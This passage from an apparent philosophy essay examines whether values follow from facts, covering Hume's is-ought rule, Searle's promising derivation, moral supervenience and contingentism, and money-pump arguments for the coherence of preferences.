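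Pigden proved that if a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, any other word of the same type can replace it and the argument will still be valid. True premises that don't contain the word stay true whatever it means, and the conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever its premises are, so the conclusion must stay true as well. This applies to "ought" like any other word. One of Prior's examples begins with the premise that undertakers are church officers. It follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent, but it also follows that if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs.

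The proof doesn't work for words that belong to logic itself, such as "not" and "all". Mavrodes's argument depends on the meaning of "ought", so if the argument is logically valid, "ought" has to be one of these words. Pigden denies that there is any logic of "ought". He says Luther believed every human act was necessary but some were forbidden, so people ought to do things they cannot do. Pigden doesn't defend this view, but he thinks it would be absurd to call it a contradiction. If he is right, "ought implies can" is a substantive claim that Mavrodes has to add as a premise, and his argument is no longer a counterexample. Russell thinks Pigden's idea of logic is too narrow, because it also excludes the inference from "it is so" to "it is possible", which almost everyone accepts.

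Gerhard Schurz, in 1991 and 1997, treated "ought" as part of logic. He proved that if the premises of a valid argument are purely descriptive, whatever comes under "ought" in the conclusion can be replaced without making the argument invalid. In Prior's first argument, the New Zealanders could be "praised pampered and preserved" instead of shot, as Pigden puts it in his 2025 review of *Barriers to Entailment*. Russell objects that Schurz needs a list of normative words before he can begin, and people who argue about Hume's rule often disagree about which words belong on it. Her own definition depends only on whether a shift can make a sentence false.

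Russell made her first attempt with Greg Restall in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010). They treat Hume's rule together with three others: universal claims don't follow from particular ones, claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, and claims about what must be so don't follow from claims about what is so. They call a sentence normative only if, in every model where it is true, some permitted change would make it false. Prior's "either ... or" sentence then counts as neither normative nor descriptive, because a permitted change can make it false where tea-drinking isn't common but not where it is.

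Vranas (2010) makes two objections to Restall and Russell's rule in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, which uses their paper's other title. The first is that the rule fails if the language contains the word "necessary", because on their definitions the descriptive sentence "A is necessary" entails the normative sentence "A is obligatory". The second, which he considers more serious, is that the rule doesn't apply to some sentences that a rule about "ought" should surely cover. For example, "Every citizen ought to vote" is trivially true in a place with no citizens, and no change in the norms would make it false there, so it isn't normative by their definition. The same is true of "If fish feel pain, the villagers ought to stay ashore".

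Russell accepted the criticism and changed "every model" to "some model". This makes both sentences normative, but it also makes Prior's "either ... or" sentence normative, so she needs the "unless" clause. In her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), she uses the same method for Hume's rule and for several barriers that philosophers rarely dispute.

Humberstone is not sure that this answers Prior. Prior wanted to know whether we can divide individual sentences into two groups so that nothing in the second ever follows from sentences in the first. Russell judges the premises of an argument as a set and allows exceptions. Humberstone thinks that this concedes Prior's point and then proves something else. But Humberstone's objection doesn't affect the use of the theorem here, because every sentence in the description of a factual possibility is descriptive on its own, so the whole description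 is too.

Toomas Karmo proposed a different solution in 1988. His example, which Humberstone quotes, is the argument that everything Alfie says is true, and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere, so everyone ought to be sincere. Neither premise looks normative. But if both are true, changing the norms so that they didn't require sincerity would make the first one false. So Karmo counts the first premise as normative in that situation, though it might not be if Alfie talked only about the weather. Russell thinks that whether a sentence is normative should depend on its meaning, and that its meaning doesn't change with what Alfie says.

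### Logic and meaning

Openness depends on what a person who understands the words can suppose without contradiction, which may be less than logic alone allows. "Tom is a bachelor" doesn't entail "Tom is unmarried" by its logical form, but nobody who understands both sentences can accept the first and reject the second. Facts and values might be linked in a similar way. Pigden argued in 1989 that even if no moral conclusion follows logically from non-moral premises, a moral word could still mean the same as some non-moral expression.

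Suppose a philosopher thinks that what people ought to do is, by definition, whatever causes the least suffering. She will allow only models in which the ideal worlds are the ones with the least suffering. The facts then settle which worlds are ideal, so no shifts are possible and no sentence counts as normative by Russell's definition. Russell's theorem is still true in her system, but there are no normative sentences for it to apply to. The theorem can't be used to refute her, because it rests on the same assumption as Gibbard's model, that different ideals can go with the same facts.

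Moore's question, "It's painful, but is it bad?", is evidence against defining "bad" as "painful", because people who understand both words seem able to ask it. But facts and values might be linked in meaning without a definition, either by an institution such as promising or by words that describe and judge at the same time.

### Searle's derivation from promising

In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), John Searle starts with the fact that Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In suitable circumstances, anyone who utters these words makes a promise, so Jones promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones placed himself under one. He is therefore under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle thinks these steps rely only on what promising is and on further facts about the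 situation, not on any moral principle.

The usual reply is that "obligation" can mean either what the rules of a practice require or what someone ought to do. An anthropologist who thinks promises are a foolish superstition could report that Jones now has an obligation under the local rules, just as someone who despises chess can report that a player must move out of check. Her report doesn't entail that Jones ought to pay. Searle answered that people who say without the anthropologist's detachment that Jones promised have already accepted that promises bind.

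But then an earlier step has a problem, because "Jones promised" can mean two things. It can mean only that he said certain words in a community with certain rules. No shift could make that false, but after a shift, a world in which he keeps the money can be ideal, so "Jones ought to pay" doesn't follow. It can also mean that he really bound himself to pay. Then it does follow that, other things being equal, he ought to pay. But a shift can now make "Jones promised" false, so it no longer follows from his words and the local rules. The derivation seems to work because we read "promised" in the first way when we ask whether "Jones promised" is a fact, and in the second when we ask what follows from it.

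Searle could insist that the two readings can't be separated, and that anyone who understands the institution has to accept both. Then someone who knew all about promising but thought that promises didn't bind would be contradicting himself, though it seems more natural to say that he was wrong. Even if Searle were right, it would follow only that every coherent value system has to give some weight to promises, and H and S could both do that and still disagree about fish.

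### Words that describe and judge

Philippa Foot proposed a shorter route from facts to values in 1958. In her example, as Humberstone reports it, the premise is that an action caused offence by indicating lack of respect, and the conclusion is that the action was rude. The premise looks like a plain fact, but calling an action rude normally expresses disapproval.

Foot herself allows that a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate, so even if "That was rude" follows from the facts, "You ought not to have done it" does not. The facts may still entail the weaker judgment that the rudeness counts against the action, but an egoist could deny even this. He might know exactly which actions people call rude and see nothing against them except the trouble they cause him. Humberstone thinks Foot would have found such a person perverse, which may be fair, but perverse values can still be coherent.

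Philosophers often split words such as "cruel" into a description and a verdict, so that "cruel" means something like "causes suffering on purpose, and is bad for that reason". The description is factual, the verdict expresses an attitude or a value, and the verdict doesn't follow from the description. Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), argued that nobody can carry out the split. Before there were anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain on purpose, but they were not normally cruel. A person can also be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by leading a gifted young woman astray to stop her from fulfilling her promise. Putnam thought that we can pick out cruel acts only if we share, or can at least imagine, the concern that gives the word its point.

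If this is right, a description without the word "cruel" doesn't logically entail which acts are cruel. Anyone who wants to derive values from such descriptions then has one more thing they can't derive. Putnam himself concluded that we should stop thinking of facts as what is left when we take out words like "cruel". He opposed a sharp division between facts and values, and would not have started with factual possibilities as defined here.

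Suppose we put "cruel" back into the description, and everyone in the village agrees that it is cruel to leave a fish gasping on the deck for fun. An H villager could still say that cruelty to fish isn't wrong, since only human interests count. If someone objects that this misuses "cruel", because the word already implies that the act is wrong, he can stop using it for fish. Similarly, an atheist may know which remarks believers call blasphemous but not use the word himself, because he doesn't think the remarks offend against anything. Whether the H villager keeps the word or drops it, the villagers still disagree about value, and their disagreement now includes which words to use.

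Foot had a more general doubt about how far values could vary independently of facts. She imagined a moral eccentric who says that a man is good because he clasps and unclasps his hands and never turns north-north-east after turning south-south-west. She doubted that "good" has an evaluative meaning that could be attached to just anything. If she is right, the meaning of "good" rules out some of the value systems counted earlier. But H and S are unlike the eccentric's view, since one is about human interests and the other is about suffering and hunger, and anybody can see why people might care about those.

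### Truth and supervenience

In his 2025 review, Pigden argues that Russell's theorem doesn't support the view, held by some philosophers, that value claims can't be true or false if they don't follow from facts. We can't deduce that all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia from the fact that Burgess and Maclean did, because there might be other spies who stayed in Britain, as Blunt and Cairncross did. We also can't deduce what will happen from what has already happened. Russell explains these failures in essentially the same way as the failure to get an "ought" from an "is", and nobody concludes that claims about all the spies, or about the future, are neither true nor false. So the theorem is compatible with realism about values.

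Pigden also argues that facts don't logically entail values even if values supervene on facts, meaning that two situations can't differ in value without differing in some fact. If values do supervene, the facts about the village may necessitate that fishing is wrong. But Pigden points out that a sentence of the form "If the facts are like this, fishing is wrong" may be necessarily true without being a truth of logic, just as "If this is water, it is H2O" is.

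A shift therefore only tests whether an argument is valid, and a realist can use one without believing that the norms could really have been different.

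## Whether the facts fix the values in some other way

Many realists think that the norms could not have been different. They agree that no description of the village logically entails that fishing is wrong, but they think the facts still settle whether it is, much as the chemical make-up of a liquid settles whether it is water. If they are right, each factual possibility has exactly one correct valuation. Only four of the eight pairs in Gibbard's model of the village could then have been actual, and adding values to the facts would create no extra possibilities.

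A thought experiment supports them. Suppose a second village is exactly like the first, with the same fish, nets, stores of grain, history and future. An S villager says that fishing is wrong in her own village but not in the other. When her neighbours ask what the difference is, she replies that the villages differ only in whether fishing is wrong. An H villager would find this as baffling as anyone else.

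### What supervenience says

The S villager violates supervenience because she allows a difference in value without a difference in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* distinguishes several versions. Under *weak* supervenience, two acts in the same possible world that are alike in every factual respect must be alike in value. *Strong* supervenience extends this requirement to acts in different possible worlds. Under *global* supervenience, two worlds with all the same facts must have all the same values.

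Weak supervenience is compatible with openness. The encyclopedia notes that it allows one possible world where the right acts are always those that maximise happiness, and another where they are always those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. Strong supervenience rules this out. In the village, strong supervenience means that H can't be correct in one world while S is correct in another with the same facts, but it doesn't imply which of the two is correct.

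It is hard to say which facts count. If values supervene on *natural* facts, then worlds that differ only in how their gods treat one another can't differ in value, but it seems they might. If values supervene on *non-ethical* facts, anyone who thinks that goodness simply is pleasure has a problem, because two worlds that differed only in pleasure would then differ only ethically. If the ethical facts are included too, the thesis is trivial. A factual possibility avoids these problems because its description leaves out only words like "good" and "wrong", so it can contain gods and pleasures. The encyclopedia also mentions a worry that a language like ours may have too few descriptive words to capture every difference that matters.

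We also have to ignore facts about identity, as McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*. Otherwise "being this very village" would count as a factual difference, and no two villages could be factually alike.

### Why most philosophers accept it

McPherson and Plunkett begin their case for strong supervenience with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that another act could be right if it matched this one in the amount taken, the method, how far customers trusted the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed. The same goes for other acts, from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat, and one general thesis is better than an endless list of separate impossibilities.

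They also draw on Henry Sidgwick, who thought that we have to put up with something arbitrary in the physical world, but that with right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". A physicist may have to say that the universe just happened to start in a certain state. It is much harder to accept that fishing just happens to be wrong in one place and not in another.

R. M. Hare noticed in 1952 that if someone calls one act right and another wrong but insists they are alike in every other way, we begin to suspect he is misusing the words. This suggests that supervenience is part of what "wrong" means. But if the meaning of "wrong" also determined *which* facts make an act wrong, either H or S would be a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder version, on which it is a conceptual truth that every wrong act has some factual feature that metaphysically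 necessitates its wrongness, but not a conceptual truth which feature that is. Both sides in the village can accept this. The S villager thinks one such feature is causing fish pain when there is plenty else to eat, while the H villager thinks the feature always involves human interests.

Expressivists who don't believe in moral properties can treat supervenience as the rule that it is a mistake to judge two cases differently while believing they are factually the same. Gibbard explains this rule as a demand for consistency in planning. H villagers and S villagers can both follow it, so this form of supervenience doesn't make the facts fix the values either.

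### Jackson's argument

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson used supervenience to argue that ethical properties are descriptive properties. A simplified version of his argument, applied to wrongness, goes like this.

1. For every possible wrong act, write out a complete factual description of the act and the world it belongs to.
2. By strong supervenience, any possible act that fits one of these descriptions is wrong.
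3. Join all the descriptions with "or" to make one enormous description, D.
4. Every possible wrong act fits D, and every possible act that fits D is wrong.
5. D contains no ethical words, so "wrong" is necessarily equivalent to a descriptive predicate.
6. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property.
7. So wrongness is a descriptive property.

If the four village cases were the only possibilities, fishing were the only act, and S were correct, D would be the short description "fishing when fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat". In reality, D might be infinitely long and have no pattern. The encyclopedia reports Margaret Little's view that such a description would be too specific to explain anything, and so would not be a moral principle.

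Critics mostly attack step 6. Equal sides and equal angles always go together in triangles, but only the first is a matter of length, so these look like two properties. Campbell Brown defends the step by arguing that we should believe in a property only if it helps explain something, and that it can do so only by distinguishing between possibilities. Since wrongness and D apply to the same acts in every possibility, counting them as two properties would explain nothing more. His opponents, following Kit Fine, think that explanations can depend on finer distinctions than this. For example, the pain an act causes may explain why it is wrong, but its wrongness doesn't explain why it causes pain. Jackson's defenders can reply that we have two ways of thinking about one property, and I don't think either example shows that they are mistaken.

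This dispute matters less for openness than it might seem. By step 5 the facts already necessitate which acts are wrong, so the extra room is gone, at least among real possibilities. But none of the seven steps helps anyone find out what D contains. An H villager and an S villager could both accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether any act of fishing fits D.

Jackson also proposed, as Hattiangadi (2018) explains in *Moral supervenience*, that moral words get their meaning from a network of platitudes. Some connect moral words with each other, such as "if something is good, it is not bad". Others connect moral judgment with motivation, or facts with values, as in "if an experience is pleasant, it is to some extent good". On his view, the platitudes that belong to our *mature* moral theory determine which property each word picks out. Someone who understood the words perfectly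 and knew all the facts could then work out every moral truth. If this is right, either the H villagers or the S villagers are contradicting themselves in a way nobody has yet noticed, and conceptual openness fails as well.

Hattiangadi objects that this makes some real disagreements impossible. She imagines a people she calls the Evils, who speak a language very like English but accept "if something is painful, it is to some extent good". On Jackson's account, their word "good" picks out a different property from ours, so each side would be right about its own property and we would not disagree. But it seems obvious that we disagree with them about whether pain is good. This is a strong objection, and it applies to any view on which the meaning of "good" or "wrong" includes a principle that leads from facts to values.

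### Moral contingentism

Strong supervenience is especially hard for non-naturalists to explain, because it ties wrongness, in every possible world, to things like pain and hunger that they think are radically unlike it. We can explain why everything scarlet must be red, because being scarlet is a way of being red. McPherson and Plunkett argue that non-naturalists have no comparable explanation of strong supervenience, and that unexplained necessary connections between such different properties count significantly against a theory.

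One response is to deny strong supervenience. *Moral contingentism* is the view that the basic moral principles are true but could have been false. Everybody agrees that some moral principles are like this. *Against Moral Contingentism* (Väyrynen 2021) uses an example from Rosen, in which kicking dogs for fun is wrong but might not have been, because dogs could have had shells like armadillos and not minded. The dispute is about principles that don't depend on such facts. One candidate is the utilitarian principle that one ought to produce as much happiness as possible, because it applies whether or not dogs have shells.

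Fine suggested in 2002 that these principles hold with *normative necessity*, which is distinct from metaphysical necessity. Similarly, the laws of physics rule out travel faster than light, but many philosophers think those laws could have been different.

Gideon Rosen developed the idea in *What is normative necessity?* (2020). On his analysis, a truth is normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. The principle about kicking dogs isn't normatively necessary, because it would have been false if dogs had had shells. If S is correct, its basic principle is normatively necessary, because it would still have been wrong to cause suffering except to prevent human hunger even if fish had felt nothing or everyone in the village had loved fishing.

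Rosen's argument against strong supervenience uses another idea of Fine's, that every metaphysical necessity comes from the nature of something. Suppose that goodness is necessarily equivalent to a long natural description like D. If the equivalence comes from the nature of goodness, then goodness has a definition in natural terms, and non-naturalism is false. If it comes from the nature of the things in the description, then goodness is part of the nature of ordinary physical things such as protons, which it surely isn't. So anyone who accepts both non-naturalism and Fine's account of necessity has to give up strong supervenience.

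Stephanie Leary proposes that some properties, such as pain, are tied by their nature to both natural facts and values. On her view, it is part of the nature of pain that certain nerve activity produces it and also that it is bad. This would link nerve activity to badness without defining badness in natural terms. McPherson and Plunkett are unconvinced. Hattiangadi argues that if the existence of pain guarantees the existence of badness, then badness is not the separate kind of thing that non-naturalists believe in.

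In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics* (2020), Rosen applies the same approach to a fellow realist, T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon explains particular facts about reasons by combining contingent facts with pure normative principles. He suggests that these principles are metaphysically necessary, but Rosen thinks that some of them are necessary only in a weaker sense.

### Two worlds with the same facts

Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, have exactly the same facts. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a woman on a footbridge pushes a man into its path. He dies and the five live. In A, utilitarianism is true, so she did what she ought to have done. In B, deontology is true, by which I mean that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, so she did something wrong. The newspapers in the two worlds print the same reports, the woman feels the same regret, and philosophers write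 the same books about what she did.

A contingentist thinks both worlds are possible, but can keep much of what makes supervenience attractive. If the utilitarian principle holds everywhere in A, any two acts in A that are factually alike have the same value. The principle would still have held if there had been four people on the track, or if everybody in A had been a deontologist. Hattiangadi also accepts that anyone exactly like Martin Luther King in all natural respects would have been a good person, because when we imagine such a person we keep our own world's moral principles fixed.

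Her argument that worlds like A and B are both possible starts from what is conceivable. Let N be a complete statement of the natural facts, T the statement that nothing exists beyond what N requires, and M any moral truth. Strong supervenience implies □(NT ⊃ M), meaning that necessarily, if N and T are true, so is M. But it seems conceivable that N and T are true and M is false. If utilitarianism is true, deontologists are mistaken about what the woman ought to have done, but they understand the words and aren't contradicting themselves.

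It is much harder to imagine a world where Hitler did everything he actually did and none of it was wrong. Hattiangadi follows Alison Hills in suggesting that disgust, not contradiction, prevents us from imagining it. Either way, her argument needs only one conceivable example, which the trolley case provides.

Not everything conceivable is possible. When we try to conceive of water that isn't H2O, we are really conceiving of a world where some other liquid fills the rivers. Hattiangadi thinks we can't redescribe moral cases in this way if non-naturalism is true. "Water" picks out whatever liquid turns out to fill our rivers, but "wrong" picks out the same property however the facts turn out. She calls concepts like wrongness *super-rigid*, a term from David Chalmers. If we conceive of a world where pushing the man is wrong, we are conceiving of wrongness itself, so that world is really possible.

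I think this last step is too quick. Super-rigidity guarantees that we are thinking about wrongness and not something that merely resembles it, but it doesn't guarantee that every coherent story about wrongness describes a possible world. Hattiangadi herself mentions the comparison with God. We can conceive that God exists and also that he doesn't, even if God, should he exist, exists necessarily. She answers that non-naturalists have no good explanation of why moral principles would be necessary. That may be true, but then her argument rests mostly on the lack of an explanation, and conceivability adds little to it.

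The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related reply with an example. Someone who has forgotten plutonium's atomic number can conceive of plutonium atoms with 100 protons, and also of plutonium atoms with 110. But they know that all plutonium atoms have the same number of protons, so they don't conclude that both kinds could exist. In the same way, we can suppose that utilitarianism is true and suppose that it is false, without being able to make sense of A and B as both possible.

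### Lange and Dreier

Marc Lange argued in 2018 against the view that normative necessity is weaker than metaphysical necessity. He thinks that if it were weaker, all the metaphysical necessities would have to remain true under any supposition consistent with them, even if that meant giving up a normative necessity. He offers examples that don't follow this pattern.

Suppose that either water is not H2O or torturing people for fun is fine. On the contingentist's view, this is consistent with all the metaphysical necessities, because torture could have been fine. By Lange's condition, the contingentist then has to say that if the supposition had been true, water would still have been H2O and torture would have been fine. I see no reason to prefer this to the opposite answer, that torture would still have been wrong and water would not have been H2O. Our belief that torture is wrong seems at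 least as hard to give up as our belief that water is H2O.

A contingentist can reply that one necessity can be weaker than another without being easier to dislodge. On the definitions that Hattiangadi takes from Rosen, a metaphysical necessity is true in all possible worlds, and a normative necessity is true in all possible worlds that share our moral principles. So every metaphysical necessity is a normative necessity, but if our moral principles fail in some possible world, some normative necessities are not metaphysical ones. Normative necessity is then weaker in a perfectly good sense, which doesn't depend on which truths we would keep under odd suppositions. Lange's argument therefore depends on whether his condition is part of what it is for one necessity to be weaker than another.

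James Dreier objects that contingentism would make parents lucky in a way that is hard to believe. If it is true, there may be a world factually just like ours in which a parent's love for a child is evil, or doesn't matter at all. Väyrynen notes that Rosen takes worlds with different moral principles to be more remote from ours than any world that differs only in ordinary facts. This helps to explain how our moral beliefs could be reliable, since such worlds are too remote to count against their reliability, but it doesn't make the luck less strange.

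*Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* (2023) argues that Rosen's view creates a deeper problem for realists who think persons are an especially valuable kind of being. If moral principles are contingent, nothing about persons guarantees that they matter more than pebbles.

### Väyrynen on authority

Väyrynen objects by asking why anyone should obey a moral principle that could have been different. He supposes that deontology is true in his world and utilitarianism is true in another world with the same facts, where his exact counterpart, Wayne, lives. Väyrynen ought not to push the man off the bridge, but Wayne ought to. They have the same character, history and evidence, and each is in his world because of what Väyrynen calls a modal lottery.

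A rule can truly apply to someone without having any real authority over him, so it isn't enough to say that different principles are true in the two worlds. A club's rules may forbid its members to wear sneakers, for example, and a member may reasonably ask why he should care. Most people think morality has more authority than a club's rules. So if deontology has authority over Väyrynen while utilitarianism has authority over Wayne, there should be a relevant difference between the two people, and Väyrynen considers what it might be.

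The difference can't lie in the facts, which are the same in both worlds, and he thinks it can't lie in what the principles require either. Utilitarians argue that there is no moral difference between killing and letting die, and deontologists argue that we must not treat people as mere means. These arguments are equally persuasive in both worlds, because neither has a premise about which world the trolley is in. The only remaining difference is that Väyrynen and Wayne are two people in two worlds, which seems no more important than one of them acting on Tuesday and the other on Thursday.

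Hattiangadi compares moral principles with laws of nature. Nobody is troubled that there is no deep explanation of why our physical laws hold in our world and not in others, so she sees no reason to be troubled about moral principles. Väyrynen answers that he is asking for a justification, not that kind of explanation, and that the question doesn't arise for laws of nature because nobody has to choose which of them to follow.

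Harjit Bhogal, in *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, doubts that the necessity of moral principles would explain their authority. Contingentists and their opponents can both describe Wayne's world, and they disagree only about whether to call it possible. If it is puzzling why deontology has authority over us, it is hard to see how calling Wayne's world impossible would solve the puzzle. Bhogal compares the theory that right acts are those God commands. People who find that theory arbitrary will still find it arbitrary if they learn that God and his commands are necessary.

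I think Bhogal is mostly right about this. Väyrynen has an answer to the comparison with physics, but his opponents still need to explain why the true principles have authority, and "they could not have been otherwise" isn't an explanation. His argument does show that contingentism has a drawback outside metaphysics, since a contingentist has to tell Wayne that his arguments for utilitarianism are sound and tell his double here that the same arguments are not.

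### Bhogal on laws of nature

Bhogal asks why most philosophers think that moral principles are necessary but laws of nature are not. The two look alike, since in both cases particular facts can easily vary while the general principles stay the same. If Margot punches Kosta, her punch might have been acceptable had they been in a wrestling match, but the moral principles would have been the same. Similarly, if Hewan breaks a window with a ball, she might have thrown it more gently, but the laws of physics would not have changed.

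Some philosophers think the laws of nature are necessary, and Bhogal considers whether their reasons carry over to morality. One reason is that if laws were contingent, mass and charge could swap roles, and nobody could detect the difference. The difference between worlds A and B is undetectable in the same way. But Bhogal thinks contingentists can cope with this. Even if different acts were right, rightness would still be connected with what we have reason to do, so it wouldn't be an empty label. And we would still have difficulty telling A from B even if one of them were impossible.

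The other reason is more promising. Some philosophers think that two objects attract each other because of their masses, and that no separate law is needed. Bhogal finds the corresponding thought about morality more convincing. Suppose killing is wrong because a special relation, N, holds between killing and wrongness, and other moral facts depend on N in the same way. Then it seems we should accept that if the facts about N were different, we should not comfort a partner who is in pain. But a decent person would treat her partner's pain as reason enough, and would not let the decision depend on an obscure relation between properties.

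If no separate principle is needed, the connection between killing and wrongness must come from the natures of killing and wrongness. Things have their natures necessarily, so moral principles would be necessary too. Bhogal doesn't commit to this view. He points out that it may be a form of naturalism, since natural facts would explain moral facts on their own. Non-naturalists who adopt it might have to give up the belief that made supervenience puzzling for them.

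The view also leaves open whether the facts fix the whole truth about value. If it is in the nature of mass to obey certain laws, there could still be a world without mass that contains something similar, "schmass", which obeys other laws. Likewise, even if wrongness is necessarily connected with killing, there might be worlds without wrongness that contain something similar, with different principles. Bhogal finds it hard to see what would stop a non-naturalist from accepting such worlds. If they are possible and have the same facts as ours, the facts don't fix the whole truth about value, even though no moral principle could have been false.

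### What is left of openness

The main views have different consequences for the case where fish feel pain and there is plenty else to eat.

| View | Which systems can we suppose to be correct without contradiction? | Which could really have been correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "wrong" and the facts together settle every verdict (Jackson) | only one | only one |
| The facts necessitate the values, but not because of what "wrong" means | H and S | at most one of them |
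| Moral contingentism | H and S | possibly both |

On the view in the middle row, the space of values is larger than the space of facts in conceptual possibility but not in metaphysical possibility. This seems to me the most defensible position for a realist. It fits both the strong impression that identical villages must have the same values and the impression that H villagers and S villagers understand what they are saying. Contingentism would make the space larger in both senses, but the case for it depends on non-naturalism and disputed views about necessity, and Rosen claims only that it is not obviously mistaken. Expressivists can accept the second column of the middle row, but they will understand the third as a question about which system to adopt.

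Simon Blackburn thought that realists had no right to hold that the facts fix the values without conceptually entailing them. If the facts about a village don't conceptually entail whether fishing there is wrong, we can suppose that it is or that it isn't. Blackburn asked why, if wrongness is a property, we can't also suppose that fishing is wrong in only one of two identical villages. He thought expressivists could explain why we can't, since attitudes are supposed to guide decisions and could hardly do so if they varied between identical cases. His critics reply that guiding decisions requires consistency only across situations fairly like our own, not across every possible world.

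Realists can answer with the plutonium example. The forgetful person doesn't know how many protons plutonium has, but he knows something general about plutonium, so he can suppose either number but not a mixture. A villager can likewise know that the facts determine whether fishing is wrong without knowing whether it is. Even if she learnt every fact about her village, she would still have to decide between H and S, and whatever she concluded would also apply to the village's exact double.

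## How much coherence and reason rule out

Coherence rules out a lot, but most of what it rules out is nothing anyone would have called a value system. A villager who knows all the facts but can't decide between H and S therefore probably can't settle the choice by showing that one of them is incoherent.

Suppose a villager can fish, farm or trade for a living, and has a preference between each pair of options. There are three pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them are rankings. The other two are circular, such as preferring fishing to farming, farming to trading, and trading to fishing. *Transitivity* is the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it excludes both circular patterns. With ten options, it excludes all but about one pattern in ten million. But it doesn't exclude any of the rankings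 of situations counted earlier, because every ranking is transitive.

Decision theorists add requirements that mostly concern risk. Under expected utility theory, each outcome can be given a number so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) derives the theory from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These axioms don't exclude any ranking of the four village cases either. We can give the top-ranked case 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1, and rank all gambles by their average points. The resulting preferences satisfy every axiom, whether the ranking puts fish pain at the bottom or at the top.

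### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose Ann has the circular preferences above and owns a fishing licence. A dealer offers her a market stall for the licence, and she accepts because she prefers trading to fishing. He offers her a farm for the stall, and she accepts again. Then he offers to return the licence in exchange for the farm and one coin. If she prefers fishing to farming even slightly, she will pay some small amount to switch. She now has what she started with, minus a coin, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

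Ann can avoid this by looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that taking the farm would lead her to buy back the licence. She would rather trade than fish with one coin less, so she takes the stall and stops there, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson has a version that works even if she looks ahead. The dealer announces three offers and says he will leave as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps her licence without paying anything.

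| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a coin and keep the licence | fishing, one coin poorer | farming | **accept** |
| 2. Swap the licence for a farm | farming | trading | accept |
| 3. Swap the licence for a stall | trading | fishing | accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. Ann would accept the third offer, because she prefers trading to fishing. Refusing the second offer would leave her trading, and she prefers farming to that. So refusing the first offer would leave her farming, and she prefers fishing to farming even if it costs her a coin. She therefore pays a coin for a licence she could have kept for nothing, even though she knew which offers were coming.

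Ann could escape by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping to it. But Gustafsson's argument assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still available, and when the third offer comes, Ann prefers the stall. Someone might also object that she will probably never meet such a dealer. Gustafsson answers that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on what situations she happens to be in.

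Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that philosophers have disputed whether people with circular preferences can be exploited and whether that would make them irrational. He adds that the classic money pump argument doesn't cover other failures of transitivity. For example, someone might be indifferent between fishing and farming, and between farming and trading, but prefer fishing to trading.

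It is also harder to show that a coherent person must be able to compare everything. Suppose Ann has no preference between the licence and the stall, and still wouldn't have one if either were worth a coin less. She might swap the licence for the stall, then the stall for the licence minus a coin. But her preferences don't require the second swap, so the dealer may gain nothing. Gustafsson thinks her preferences are still at fault, because they let her lose a coin for nothing without choosing irrationally at any step. If he is wrong, coherence rules out even less, since it allows partial rankings as well as complete ones.

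### Which differences may matter

John Broome raised a more serious problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are his options, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly.

Maurice's preferences are circular but make sense. We can remove the circle by dividing "staying at home" into two outcomes, depending on whether staying makes him a coward. He then has an ordinary ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst: staying at home without being a coward, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

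Unfortunately, the same method works for anybody. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we divide "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences become transitive too. Ann can escape the dealer in the same way, by saying that paying for a licence she could have had for nothing is a separate outcome, which she likes less than farming.

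Even an agent that keeps going round a cycle of choices may be coherent. A contributor to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that orthodox decision theory allows an agent that ranks whole histories to pay for every trip round the cycle. Ann, for example, might like a change of work every season and think each change well worth a coin.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to exclude value systems by looking for incoherence. A factual possibility is complete, so it includes what people turned down as well as what they chose. Suppose Ann chooses once from each pair of her three options. Each choice is between two complete situations, and taking an option over one alternative is a different situation from taking it over another. Her three choices therefore involve six different situations, and whatever she picks, some ranking of the six agrees with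 all her choices.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. On his view, cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may count it as a difference. Gustafsson uses much the same rule to argue that Ann can't escape the dealer.

However, the rule implies that some preferences are irrational on their own, which followers of Hume deny. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that reason puts no limits on preferences, from moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Broome argues that the moderate position fails, because without a rule about which differences may matter, no pattern of choices is irrational.

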